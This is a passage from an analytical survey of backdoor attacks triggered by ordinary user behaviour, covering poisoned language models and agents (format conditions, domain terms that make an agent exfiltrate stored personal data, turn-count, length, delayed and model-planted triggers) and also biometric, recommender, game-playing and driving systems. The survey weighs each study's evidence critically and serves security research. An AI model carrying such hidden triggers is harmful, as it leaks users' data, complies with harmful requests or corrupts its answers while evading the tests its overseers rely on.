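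Nobody knows how precise the trigger is. With no condition in the request, the models poisoned at 5% answered fewer than 4% of harmful questions. He and colleagues also want the model to behave normally under other conditions, but they report no separate results for near misses, such as a request for a long answer, for Spanish instead of French, or for a list of bullet points. A model that had learned to misbehave after any instruction about format would do just as well in their tests, but it would be much easier to discover.

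At the highest poisoning rate, GPT-3.5's MMLU accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.1% with the first payload and to 67.2% with the second. An owner who compared the poisoned model with the original might notice a drop of that size.

### Terms from one line of work

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* combines a trigger of this kind with a more damaging payload. Its attack, Back-Reveal, responds to technical terms that people in one field naturally use together, wherever the terms appear in the request. These might be "OBS" (a recording program) and "Twitch" (a streaming site) for livestreamers, "memory" and "care" for relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, or "backprop" and "assignment" for students of AI.

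Once triggered, the agent uses its memory tool to read what it has stored about the user, then sends this to the attacker's server in what looks like an ordinary search. It still answers the question, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Nemo 12B and gpt-oss-20b, and tested each on 1,000 triggered requests and 5,000 general ones, using invented personal data. The ranges below cover all three models, and for the ASR also all three fields:

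| Terms required | ASR | False activations on general requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

These figures favour longer triggers, but the ASR leaves out requests that lack one of the terms, so it doesn't show how much less often a longer trigger would activate. Suppose that 40% of streamers' requests mention OBS, 10% mention both OBS and Twitch, and 1% also mention RTMP, a technical standard for sending video. The backdoor would then leak data in about 38% of their requests with a one-term trigger, 10% with two terms and 1% with three. The second term removes most of the false activations, so an attacker has little reason to use more than two or three, and the researchers use triggers of that length in their later experiments.

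The test for false activations was easy, because its general requests come from Alpaca's instruction data and few of them have anything to do with streaming or dementia. The researchers report no rate for people in the same field who use only some of the terms, such as a teacher who records lectures with OBS and has never used Twitch. Some requests from people who aren't the intended victims would also meet the condition. For example, "How should I care for the memory in my laptop?" contains both "memory" and "care", so the trigger would be working as designed if the model leaked data in response.

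The terms identify a user's occupation or circumstances only indirectly. Test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) respond to more direct signs, including acute emotional distress and a claim to hold a federal post.

Back-Reveal used 2,500 generated training examples for each set of terms, and 125,000 for each field. That much data is realistic only for an attacker who trains the model and offers it for download, perhaps as a specialist assistant for streamers. A specialist assistant would also trigger the backdoor more often, because the people who download it will use the terms constantly, even if they may be rare among chatbot users as a whole.

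One leak can lead to others because the attacker's server can return text containing more trigger terms. When the model repeats them in its answer, the backdoor stays active even if the user's next message contains none. The researchers estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns from a user who answers every follow-up question. If the chance that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists is only 50% per turn, the estimate falls to 2.6. The researchers calculated these figures from single-turn results rather than observing conversations, and they call them an upper bound. However, their published formula and measured success rates give between 5.2 and 6.5 details for the fully cooperative user. The figure of 7.8 fits a different assumption, that the attack continues after a failed turn.

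Researchers could measure how often streamers or carers use these terms together in one request. *The Model Plants the Trigger* lists how often candidate trigger words occur in three chat datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The same counts for pairs of terms, or for requests that limit answer length, would replace most of the invented frequencies used here with real ones.

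## The course of a conversation as the trigger

A politician's name or a request for a short answer fits into a single message. Other triggers build up over a conversation, and users supply them just by carrying on. This is possible because the chat software sends the model the whole conversation again each time the user writes. If u is a user's message and a is the model's answer, the input at turn t is

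D<sub>t</sub> = (u<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …, u<sub>t</sub>)

A backdoor can respond to anything in the record of the current conversation, such as the number of turns, words scattered over several messages or a word in one of the model's own answers. The record doesn't contain other conversations, so a backdoor that counts events across many chats must store the count elsewhere.

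### The ninth answer

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, used a very simple rule:

payload if t ≥ 9

The model answers the first eight messages normally and replaces every later answer with a fixed sentence, whatever the user writes. It isn't given the turn number, but it can work it out from the markers that the chat software puts at the start of each message and answer.

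The results for four open models were:

| Model | Payload from the ninth answer on (ASR) | No payload in earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.04% | 99.89% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.64% | 99.99% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.29% | 99.96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 99.43% | 99.99% |
| Average | 98.10% | 99.96% |

Lu and colleagues tested whether the DeepSeek model produced the payload in its eighth answer, one turn too early. The payload was absent from 99.84% of eighth answers, even in conversations of about 3,800 tokens. It appeared in 96.9–98.6% of ninth answers, whether the conversation averaged 1,800 tokens or 3,900. The model had therefore learned to respond to the turn number, not the amount of text. Most experiments with behavioural triggers provide weaker evidence about what sets off the backdoor.

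The test conversations were artificial, though, because the source dataset contains few long chats and the researchers joined shorter ones to make conversations of up to 15 turns. A real user at turn nine may be correcting an earlier answer or referring back to it, which is less likely in a conversation made of separate chats. On two other collections of dialogues, the ASR averaged 91.73%, and 98.95% of the earlier answers were free of the payload. If each of the first eight answers has an independent 1.05% chance of containing the payload, about 8% of long conversations would reveal it early.

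Poisoning can worsen a model's answers even when they don't contain the payload. The poisoned models kept 100.89% of the clean models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but only 94.67% of their score on MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversation. The paper's headline figure of 97.78% is the average of the two, which partly hides the decline in conversation. Qwen's MT-Bench score fell from 7.95 to 7.00, a drop that an owner could notice by comparing the model with the original.

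Users would also notice the fixed sentence at once. A less obvious payload shortened every answer to a single sentence, starting with the ninth. GPT-4's ratings of those answers fell by 1.9 to 3.3 points out of 10, while earlier answers changed little. Users might well blame the decline on the length of the chat. This backdoor affects anyone who talks for long enough, including experts. Lu and colleagues don't report how many real conversations reach a ninth turn. Tests that ask single questions never reach it, and longer test conversations cost more to run.

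The attacker in this experiment controls part of the training code but not the data. The altered code replaces the correct answer with the payload once a conversation reaches turn nine. Given the number and length of the training conversations, it replaces about 5,600 of 23,800 answers, or 24%.

More importantly, the altered code leaves no normal ninth answers to train the model against the backdoor. Yan and colleagues found that clean examples on the trigger topic could almost eliminate their attack on Python requests. Someone who could only plant poisoned conversations would leave every ordinary long conversation in the dataset, and those would train the model against the backdoor, so the 98.10% may not carry over to data poisoning.

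### Length instead of turns

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, did use data poisoning, with the length of the input as the trigger. If L(x) is the number of tokens in the input and τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses, the rule is

payload if L(x) ≥ τ

A model can learn to use the length of a conversation as a trigger because it has to track each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Whether it learns to rely on the number of turns or the number of tokens presumably depends on which better separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

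A chat can grow past the length threshold without anyone typing a particular word. A user can also pass it in the first message by pasting in a long report, which wouldn't set off the turn-based trigger. Wen and colleagues say that 90 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor. They give this figure when describing their simplest attack, in which the model misclassifies long texts.

The researchers also built a version in which a growing conversation triggers the model to call a tool that sends the chat history to the attacker. They describe it as a proof of concept, not a fully reliable way to steal data. The damage depends on whether the surrounding software runs the model's tool calls without asking the user.

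### Triggers spread over several messages

Some backdoors need the user to do something more than once. In 2024, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, used interjections such as "haha" and punctuation such as "??" as triggers. The payload was a sentence sending the user to a website. They poisoned 2% of the training conversations for DialoGPT, an early chatbot with about 350 million parameters, and compared a trigger in one message with a trigger at the end of every message:

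| Trigger | ASR, one message | ASR, every message |
|---|---|---|
| Six interjections, average | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Six punctuation marks, average | 83.0% | 99.0% |
| "!?" alone | 57.5% | 99.8% |

Repeating the trigger helped most where a single trigger was unreliable. Part of the gain may come from how the study counted successes. An attack succeeded if the payload appeared in any answer of the conversation, so a trigger in every message gave the model several chances to produce it. The other models in the study were also very small by current standards, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

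A repeated trigger could pick out people with a habit. Someone who ends a random 10% of messages with "haha" will do so in all five messages of a five-message run only once in 100,000 runs, but someone who ends nearly every message that way will do it often. Chen and colleagues found that the attack worked better when more messages contained the trigger, though in their scenario the attacker types the triggers to make the chatbot misbehave. They checked ordinary behaviour by measuring perplexity, which hardly changed, but perplexity doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would receive the link.

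Different messages can also contain different triggers. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, built backdoors that activate only once all the triggers have appeared, anywhere in the conversation. They tested up to three triggers. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) points out that spreading triggers out makes each message look more natural, because no single message has to contain them all.

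A trigger that requires several phrases to appear anywhere in a conversation gets easier to meet as the conversation grows. Suppose that each of three everyday phrases appears in 5% of messages, independently of the others. About one message in 8,000 contains all three. After ten messages, each phrase has a 40% chance of having appeared, and all three have appeared in about 6% of conversations. After thirty messages, all three have appeared in 48% of conversations. A tester who sends single requests would therefore almost never produce the full trigger, but people who hold long conversations often would.

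### Waiting for the five-hundredth trigger

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a waiting period would make even a word as common as "the" usable as a trigger. Their backdoor keeps a count, O, of the inputs that have contained the trigger:

- while O is below 500, the model behaves normally even when the trigger is present;
- once O reaches 500, the payload appears whenever the trigger is present.

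In their illustration, a financial chatbot answers thousands of questions about a certain stock honestly. After the ten-thousandth, it starts urging people to buy.

The experiments used pairs of meaningless letter combinations as triggers, not everyday words. The models were versions of BERT, an older language model, that sort short texts into categories such as positive and negative. Ding and colleagues explain that the usual measurements don't work for a very common word, because hardly any inputs lack it. Imu and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as showing that everyday words can be triggers.

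After the waiting period, the attack success rate was 98.7–100% on the four datasets. Clean accuracy was 84.6–95.5%, less than one percentage point below that of unpoisoned models. With the printed settings, the paper's formula for the threshold gives 0 or 22, depending on which of two published values is used, but its graphs show the change at about 500.

Ding and colleagues added logic to the model file that keeps the count, so BERT itself did not learn to count. Once the count passes the threshold, this logic pushes the result towards the attacker's chosen category strongly enough to outweigh BERT's own prediction. The near-perfect success rate therefore mostly shows that the added logic works, and gives little evidence about what a language model could learn from poisoned examples.

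The wait also depends on how many people use the model. If an everyday word appears in 5% of requests, 500 triggers take about 10,000 requests. A service that handles a million requests a day would reach that total in about 14 minutes, while someone who sends 20 requests a day to a private copy would need 500 days. By default, the count also returns to zero when the model restarts. An attacker who publishes a model for anyone to download can't know any of this in advance.

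A shared count also means that the payload no longer depends only on the victim's own behaviour. The person who receives the first malicious answer may have used the word only once, after hundreds of other people used it safely. The delay can get a model through its initial tests, but once the attack begins, the payload affects 5% of all requests and the trigger is as conspicuous as it would have been without the delay.

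### Reasoning that gets worse in stages

In the "Cancerous Backdoor" of October 2026, the payload changes as the count rises. Imu and colleagues use eight ordinary words as triggers and count each word once. The table gives the four stages and, for three sets of reasoning problems, how often the answer showed exactly the intended combination, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

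| Stage | Words counted | Reasoning | Final answer | EntailmentBank | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Correct | Correct | 91.11% | 99.52% | 85.56% |
| 2 | 3–4 | Lacks a necessary step | Correct | 75.56% | 95.24% | 95.56% |
| 3 | 5–6 | Contains an error | Correct | 77.78% | 93.33% | 93.33% |
| 4 | 7–8 | Contains an error | Wrong | 96.67% | 99.05% | 92.22% |

GSM8K consists of school maths problems, while EntailmentBank and PrOntoQA test logical inference. The researchers graded the answers by hand, and the percentages for individual models are consistent with samples of only 30 problems per stage on EntailmentBank and GSM8K and 70 on PrOntoQA. Success at stage 1 means only that the model answered correctly, so it isn't evidence of an attack.

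A test that checks only final answers detects no problem in stages 2 and 3. A student learning from the explanation is already harmed at these stages, though someone who wants only the answer is not. The success rates overstate the harm at stage 4 because the published algorithm, as written, applies the staged treatment to a message only if it contains a word that hasn't been counted before. With eight words, the model can give at most two wrong answers before it goes back to normal.

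A separate program, the controller, counts the words and adds a hidden marker for the current stage to the user's message. The model does not count the words itself, but has learned a different behaviour for each marker. Without the markers, success at stage 4 fell to 1.11% on EntailmentBank and to about 50% on PrOntoQA. The user's words matter only because the controller checks for them, and it could just as easily choose a stage by the date or the account name.

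In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) produce a gradual effect without a controller. In their main example, a chatbot for psychological counselling, two dishonest contributors supply some of the training dialogues, with one playing the client and the other the counsellor. Later, an ordinary phrase from a real client leads the model to steer the conversation towards a form of help that the attacker prefers.

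The three versions of the attack alter one, three or fifteen answers in each poisoned dialogue. The fifteen-answer version is meant to keep working when the client hesitates or changes the subject. Xia and colleagues report that all three succeeded on two models and largely preserved the models' ordinary performance. They kept the number of altered answers below 10% of the number of answers in the clean data, but even a few per cent of a large collection would be a lot for two people to write.

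### A word in the model's own answer

The model can write the trigger itself, so the user doesn't have to type it. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, from October 2026, an innocent question leads the model to use the word "dormant" in its answer. If the user's next message is a harmful request, the model then answers it instead of refusing.

The researchers chose the word from counts in three chat datasets. A round is one message and its answer, and the figures give the share of English-language rounds that contain each word at least once:

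| Word | WildChat | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 93.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| explain | 5.27% | 5.67% | 5.50% |
| python | 3.94% | 0.96% | 1.42% |
| dormant | 0.193% | 0.057% | 0.020% |
| penguin | 0.089% | 0.097% | 0.065% |
| petrichor | 0.004% | 0.008% | 0.000% |

WildChat contains real conversations, so it is the best guide to ordinary use. "Dormant" appears there in about one round in 520, more than three times as often as in UltraChat and nearly ten times as often as in ChatAlpaca. An attacker who checked only ChatAlpaca would therefore underestimate how often the trigger occurs. The counts include the user's words as well as the model's, so the rate for the model's answers alone must be somewhat lower.

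Very few of these accidental triggers would have any effect, because the payload also requires a harmful request. If one message in a thousand is harmful, and harmful messages are no more likely than others to follow the word "dormant", the payload would appear in about two rounds per million. Ordinary questions after "dormant" got normal answers 97–100% of the time. The attack is mainly useful to someone who knows about the backdoor and asks a leading question first.

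With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 83.78% and 100% on four models, counting only conversations in which the model had said "dormant". The leading questions in the main test produced the word 22–60% of the time, while five hand-picked questions produced it in all 200 attempts for every model. The researchers therefore treat the ASR as the attacker's overall success rate. That is fair for an attacker who can choose the question, but it doesn't apply to users who come across the trigger by chance.

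Leading questions sometimes failed to make a model say "dormant", and these cases test whether a near miss can set off the backdoor. Gemma, the least precise of the four models at this poisoning rate, still complied with 17.3% of the harmful requests that followed such a failure, compared with 1% after an unrelated question. For Llama 2, the figures were 11.1% and 2%. The higher percentages are consistent with just 13 of 75 and 4 of 36 conversations, but they suggest that the topic, or a related word in the answer, sometimes sets off the backdoor too. Mistral showed a smaller difference and DeepSeek showed none.

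All the test conversations had two turns, with the harmful request immediately after the leading question. It is unknown whether the word would still work if it appeared much earlier in a long chat.

### How much access each attack needs

These attacks make very different demands on the attacker:

| Attack | Condition | What the attacker must control | Who supplies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
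| Wen and colleagues | Length of the input | Some fine-tuning data | Ordinary users or an accomplice |
| Xia and colleagues | An ordinary phrase | Dialogues from two contributors | Ordinary users |
| Chen and colleagues | Interjections or punctuation in several messages | Some fine-tuning data | The attacker |
| *The Model Plants the Trigger* | A word in the model's previous answer | Some fine-tuning data | The model, after a leading question |
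| Lu and colleagues | The ninth turn | The code used in fine-tuning | Ordinary users |
| Ding and colleagues | 500 earlier triggers | The finished model file, including added logic | Ordinary users, in the illustration |
| Imu and colleagues | Number of different words used | Post-training and the software that prepares the model's input | Users, through the controller |

In the attacks that needed only poisoned data, the whole trigger condition was present in the current conversation. Both attacks that keep a running count needed extra logic to store it. An assistant that saves information between chats might get around this limit, and Imu and colleagues cite work that uses a model's implicit memory to link separate conversations.

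The counting attacks need extra software, so they are a less plausible threat from someone who only contributes training data. They suit an attacker who distributes a complete model or helps set up the service, but such a person often has simpler options. For example, someone who can install Imu and colleagues' controller could instead install a program that rewrites users' requests directly, with no backdoor in the model. Defenders could also find the added logic, and Ding and colleagues concede that a careful manual inspection of the model could reveal theirs.

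## Recorded behaviour as the trigger: touch patterns, clicks and movements

Some models take as input a record of what people do, such as how they swipe, what they buy or how they drive, instead of text. The trigger for a backdoor in these models has to be in that record. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023), for example, plants backdoors in models that process the sequence of a customer's card payments.

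### A phone that recognises its owner

Continuous authentication checks throughout a session that the person using a phone is its owner. An encoder network turns each recording of typing, swiping or movement into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The system accepts the user if the new embedding is close enough to those from the owner's earlier sessions. *Probing, Attribution, and Attention in a Siamese Mouse-Dynamics Biometric Encoder* (Gahr, 2026) examines a mouse-movement verifier that works the same way.

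Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, planted a backdoor in a phone system of this kind, using public recordings of 51 people. Their encoder learns from three sequences at a time: an anchor *a* from the owner, a second sequence *p* from the owner, and a sequence *n* from somebody else. Training minimises

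max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The result is zero only when the stranger's sequence is farther from the anchor than the owner's second sequence is, by at least 1.

The attacker copies a stranger's sequence, adds the trigger to it and labels it as the owner's. The copy serves as *p*, and the original remains as *n*. At first both are about equally far from the anchor, so the formula gives about 1. The two sequences differ only in the trigger, so the encoder can reduce that value only by moving triggered sequences closer to the owner's. Anyone whose input contains the trigger should then pass as the owner. The attacker needs to know how the system prepares its data and roughly what kind of network it uses, but not the network's weights.

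The trigger is a strong, constant signal in the last 5 of a sequence's 50 time steps. If the researchers kept the original rate of 200 readings per second, it lasts 25 milliseconds. The trigger is more like a nonsense phrase than a habit, because no owner would produce it by accident. An impostor could hardly produce it by hand either, so they would have to tamper with the sensor data.

### How much the trigger helps an impostor

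Lahrech and colleagues tested two types of network on four tasks. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, while a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) looks for short local patterns. The false acceptance rate is the share of strangers whom the system accepts without the trigger, so it is the exposure rate under another name. The last column subtracts it from the ASR:

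| Task | Network | False acceptance, unpoisoned | False acceptance, poisoned | ASR | Difference made by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | LSTM | 16% | 24% | 29% | +5 points |
| Typing | 1D-CNN | 18% | 27% | 35% | +8 |
| Reading | LSTM | 18% | 23% | 31% | +8 |
| Reading | 1D-CNN | 20% | 26% | 36% | +10 |
| Browsing a gallery | LSTM | 26% | 32% | 25% | −7 |
| Browsing a gallery | 1D-CNN | 29% | 36% | 30% | −6 |
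| Tapping | LSTM | 33% | 40% | 41% | +1 |
| Tapping | 1D-CNN | 33% | 40% | 48% | +8 |

The 1D-CNN had the higher ASR on every task. Lahrech and colleagues suggest this is because the model relies on short stretches of the input, which suits a short trigger.

They also conclude that simple, repetitive tasks are more vulnerable, because the ASR was highest for tapping. But the unpoisoned systems already accepted a third of strangers on that task, since one person's taps are much like another's. The trigger added 1 and 8 points, no more than it added for reading. The results show that tapping is a poor way to recognise people, but they give little reason to think it is easier to backdoor. In the gallery task, which has the most varied movements, strangers were accepted less often with the trigger than without it. The variation may have disrupted the backdoor, as the researchers say, or the backdoor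 may simply not have worked.

The poisoning also made the systems worse overall. They accepted strangers without the trigger 5–9 percentage points more often and recognised the real owner 3–9 points less often. Lahrech and colleagues consider this stealthy compared with attacks that alter the input at the time of use, which worsened these measures more. But an owner might still notice if their phone rejected 24% of typing sequences instead of 16%. The paper doesn't give the poisoning rate, so it is unclear how much poisoned data these effects require.

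### Poisoned sequences among legitimate ones

According to the paper's abstract, the encoder's embeddings of poisoned sequences fall in dense regions of legitimate data. The paper gives no figures for this, and its plot of the sequences compares the four tasks rather than poisoned and clean data. The finding is still plausible, because the training explicitly pulls poisoned sequences towards the owner's.

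If it is right, a filter that looks for isolated embeddings would miss the poison, and might even start by removing data from honest people with unusual movements. Lahrech and colleagues nevertheless list searching the embeddings for anomalies as a possible defence for future work.

A constant, strong signal in the same few places should stand out in the raw recordings, however the poisoned encoder later processes it. A defender could also use a second encoder, trained on trusted data, which would not have learned to place a stranger's sequence near the owner's. Both checks would be harder if the trigger were a movement that people really make.

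### Shopping habits

In a recommender system, the input is a customer's history of clicks and purchases, and the attacker usually aims to promote a product. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an item that customers already like as the trigger. The attacker opens fake accounts that interact with both this item and the promoted one, so the system learns to associate the two. It then starts recommending the promoted item to people who like the trigger item.

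In one test on Amazon book data, fake accounts made up 0.1% of users, and the promoted item reached the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of the real users tested. The closest comparable attack reached none. When fake accounts made up 0.05% of users, which would be 500 accounts on a platform with a million users, the rate was 0.38%. These percentages could represent as few as 6 and 2 people out of 525, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect. They also combine all the targeted users, so they don't show how much more often the item appeared to people who liked the trigger item. This backdoor is also hard to distinguish from a recommender's normal behaviour, because any recommender learns from what people buy together.

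*Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor that responds to a type of customer. In its scenario, the attacker is a company that trains a model to predict the next item a customer will click on, and smaller platforms download the model. The company chooses a target group, which was men in one of the two datasets. In that group's training data, it replaces half of the correct next items with promoted ones from the same category. The model's only input is clicks, so it has to recognise men by what they click on.

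A promoted item reached the top ten for 1.80% of men and 0.61% of other users, compared with 0.004% in the unpoisoned model. These rates appear to be averages over the 300 promoted items. If so, promoted items took up more than five of the ten places for men and nearly two for everyone else, so the effect was large but poorly targeted.

The backdoor targeted users more precisely when the platform also gave the model profile information, such as age and gender. The attacker used a more elaborate training method for that version, and the rates were 1.59% and 0.15%. As with programming skill, a stated fact about the user was a more precise trigger than a guess from their behaviour.

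Neither attack depends on a fixed sequence of clicks. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025), the trigger is a single fake user the attacker adds to the system, so real customers do not activate it.

### An opponent who stands still

When a model plays against someone, the opponent's moves are part of its input. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, trained simulated athletes that try to lose once their opponent has stood still for a moment. The attacker, who develops the model, first trains one agent to win and another to lose as fast as possible. The attacker then trains a single network to imitate the winning agent in ordinary matches and the losing one after the trigger. This network has a memory so that it can keep trying to lose after the opponent starts moving again.

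| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Losses without trigger | Losses with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The backdoored agents won less often in all four games when their opponent used the trigger. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, however, they also lost much less often, because 69.3% of the matches ended in a tie. An attacker would have won that game more often without using the trigger.

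Wang and colleagues don't report how an agent without a backdoor performs against an opponent who stands still. Any agent might play badly against behaviour it rarely met in training, so part of the drop may not be caused by the backdoor.

How long the opponent has to stand still to trigger the backdoor depends on the game. In the four-legged game, the victim still won 40.9% of matches when the opponent paused for 5 time steps, but only 5.0% when the pause lasted 100. In the other three games, a 5-step pause cut the victim's wins by more than 40%, and in the humanoid version of Run to Goal its win rate fell from 47.1% to 11.2%. A short pause is harder to notice and loses the attacker less time in a race, but an opponent who hesitates might also set off the backdoor by accident.

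### Two cars passing at once

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other cars to trigger a backdoor in a self-driving agent. In their main example, the agent suddenly turns left when two cars pass it at the same time, one on each side. The attacker could be a contractor who labels driving data and can alter it, but doesn't control the training.

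With 10% of the data poisoned, the agent failed to reach its destination on all 100 simulated trips with the trigger, on easy, medium and hard routes. Without the trigger, it failed on 0% of easy trips, 15% of medium trips and 33% of hard trips, compared with 0%, 23% and 18% for an unpoisoned agent. The result depended on the training method. An agent that simply copied recorded driving failed on 31% of hard trips with the trigger and 35% without it.

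Chen and colleagues tested near misses, behaviour that resembles the trigger without matching it, which Wu and Sang did not do for their coding models. At first, near misses set off the backdoor almost as readily as the trigger did. A single passing car could be enough, and the agent failed on 78–100% of trips with a near miss. The researchers then added one near miss to the training data for each poisoned example, paired with correct driving. Failures on near-miss trips fell to 13% or less, and on medium and hard routes they were no more common than on trips without a trigger. An attacker who wants a precise trigger therefore has to plant twice as many examples.

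They also looked for the trigger in recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006, where it made up 0.130% of overtaking manoeuvres. They take this as evidence that the backdoor would stay hidden, which may be true for a single car. But if 1,000 cars used the model and other vehicles passed each of them 20 times a day, the trigger would occur 1,000 × 20 × 0.0013 = 26 times a day with no attacker present, and each time a car might swerve off the road.

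### How these triggers differ from text

An attacker usually can't type a trigger into a stranger's chat window, but may be able to trigger a backdoor in a stranger's car by driving near it. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates how a car could bring about trigger conditions while following normal traffic principles. The method succeeded nearly every time in typical simulated situations. In games, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) trains a separate network to choose when to perform the trigger actions, with a penalty for the time spent on them, so that the opponent gains as much as possible from a few suspicious moves. Recommenders are more like chatbots, since the attacker has to rely on what customers do themselves.

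Movements are also easier to compare than sentences. There is no agreed scale for how close "My students cannot write code" is to "I cannot write code", but the distance between two paths can be given in metres. Chen and colleagues score how well the cars' paths fit the trigger's definition, with positive scores for a fit and more negative scores for wider misses. Their near-miss examples scored −15 or lower. When they also included closer misses, with scores as high as −10, the trigger caused failures on 91% of easy trips instead of 100%, apparently because the agent began to confuse near misses with the trigger.

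Such a score measures how similar a movement is to the trigger. How common the movement is also matters to the attacker, but finding that out requires counting movements in real data. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, poisoned a model that predicts where nearby cars will go. One trigger was ordinary braking, and another was a rare pattern of slowing down, speeding up and slowing down again. With 30% of the data poisoned, predictions after the rare pattern were on average 2.9 metres from the path the attacker wanted, compared with 4.1 metres after braking. The rare pattern also did less damage to ordinary predictions. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, however, because the rare pattern was the same every time, while the braking depended on the car's speed.

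A car's position alone, 25 metres ahead or behind, was a poor trigger because the clean data already contained many cars in those positions paired with normal behaviour. Ordinary Python examples weakened Yan and colleagues' backdoor in much the same way. Drivers could also set off the backdoor by accident if they happened to be in one of those positions.

People can't repeat a movement as exactly as they can retype a phrase. If a trigger consists of five movements and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole sequence will succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A backdoor that tolerates some variation avoids this problem, but it can be hard to limit how much it tolerates. Chen and colleagues wanted theirs to respond only when the cars passed at 60 miles per hour, but it responded at speeds from 25 to 80, and extra training on near misses didn't narrow the range.

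Sensor noise can also stop a trigger from working or set off the backdoor by accident. In simulated fog, which removed 5% of the distance readings, the trigger caused failures on 89% of medium trips instead of 100%. Failures without the trigger rose from 15% to 39%, but an unpoisoned agent also drove worse in fog, so false activations may account for few of them. In all of these experiments, software performed or inserted the trigger, so they don't show how reliably a person could perform it. Someone with a stolen phone can keep trying, but a driver who gets the timing wrong may not be able to try again.

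## Evidence of harm

Nearly all of these experiments end when the payload appears in the model's output. Several other things have to happen before anyone comes to harm, and the overall probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(adoption) × P(trigger) × P(payload) × P(acceptance) × P(running) × P(damage)

Each factor is the probability of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Someone has to adopt the poisoned model, the user has to supply the trigger, the payload has to appear, the user has to accept it, the code has to run, and it has to do damage. The attack success rate (ASR) is only the third factor, P(payload).

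Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, and Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, measured acceptance by watching programmers work with poisoned coding assistants. (The second paper's Yan is not the Yan of the topic-trigger experiments.) Most of the other links have had less attention:

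| Link | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Adoption | The odds that a poisoned web comment reaches the training data (Graf and colleagues), but not how many people use poisoned models |
| Trigger | How often certain words occur in real chats (*The Model Plants the Trigger*), but not how often novices say that they can't code |
| Payload | ASRs in many experiments |
| Acceptance | Two small studies of programmers (Oh and colleagues; Yan, Wang and colleagues) |
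| Running | Agents that run the attacker's command in tests (Hu and colleagues) |
| Damage | Apparently no public case involving a backdoored language model |

Adoption is hard to study without releasing a poisoned model to the public. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three ways to compromise an AI agent before anyone uses it, including contributing poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Such a test can show what happens once a developer trains on the data, but not how many developers would. Oh and colleagues provide a little evidence in passing. They used Microsoft's official marketplace to publish the extension that connected their poisoned model to a popular code editor. The extension's description included a warning, which a real attacker would leave out, and the model's server ran only during the study.

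The last two links depend on the type of payload. Openly malicious code can do damage as soon as a novice runs the program, while a hidden weakness does damage only if somebody finds and exploits it. Both studies of programmers used hidden weaknesses.

### Thirty developers with a poisoned assistant

Oh and colleagues split 30 professional developers from three software companies into groups of ten. One group used a code completion tool, which suggests the next code as the developer types. Another used a code generation tool, which turns a request in English into a whole snippet. The third had no AI tool. Both tools ran on CodeGen 6.1B, an open model that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code when the input contained "AES.new" (a command that sets up encryption), "sql query" or "subprocess".

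These terms are behavioural triggers because a developer doing such work would probably type them anyway. But the researchers chose tasks that called for these terms, so the study doesn't show how often they come up in ordinary work.

The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a website. For the encryption task, the poisoned model suggested a key written permanently into the program and a weak encryption mode. For the other two, it suggested code that would let an outsider insert their own commands. The researchers asked the developers to act as if they were responsible for a real application, but didn't tell them the study was about security or that the tools were poisoned.

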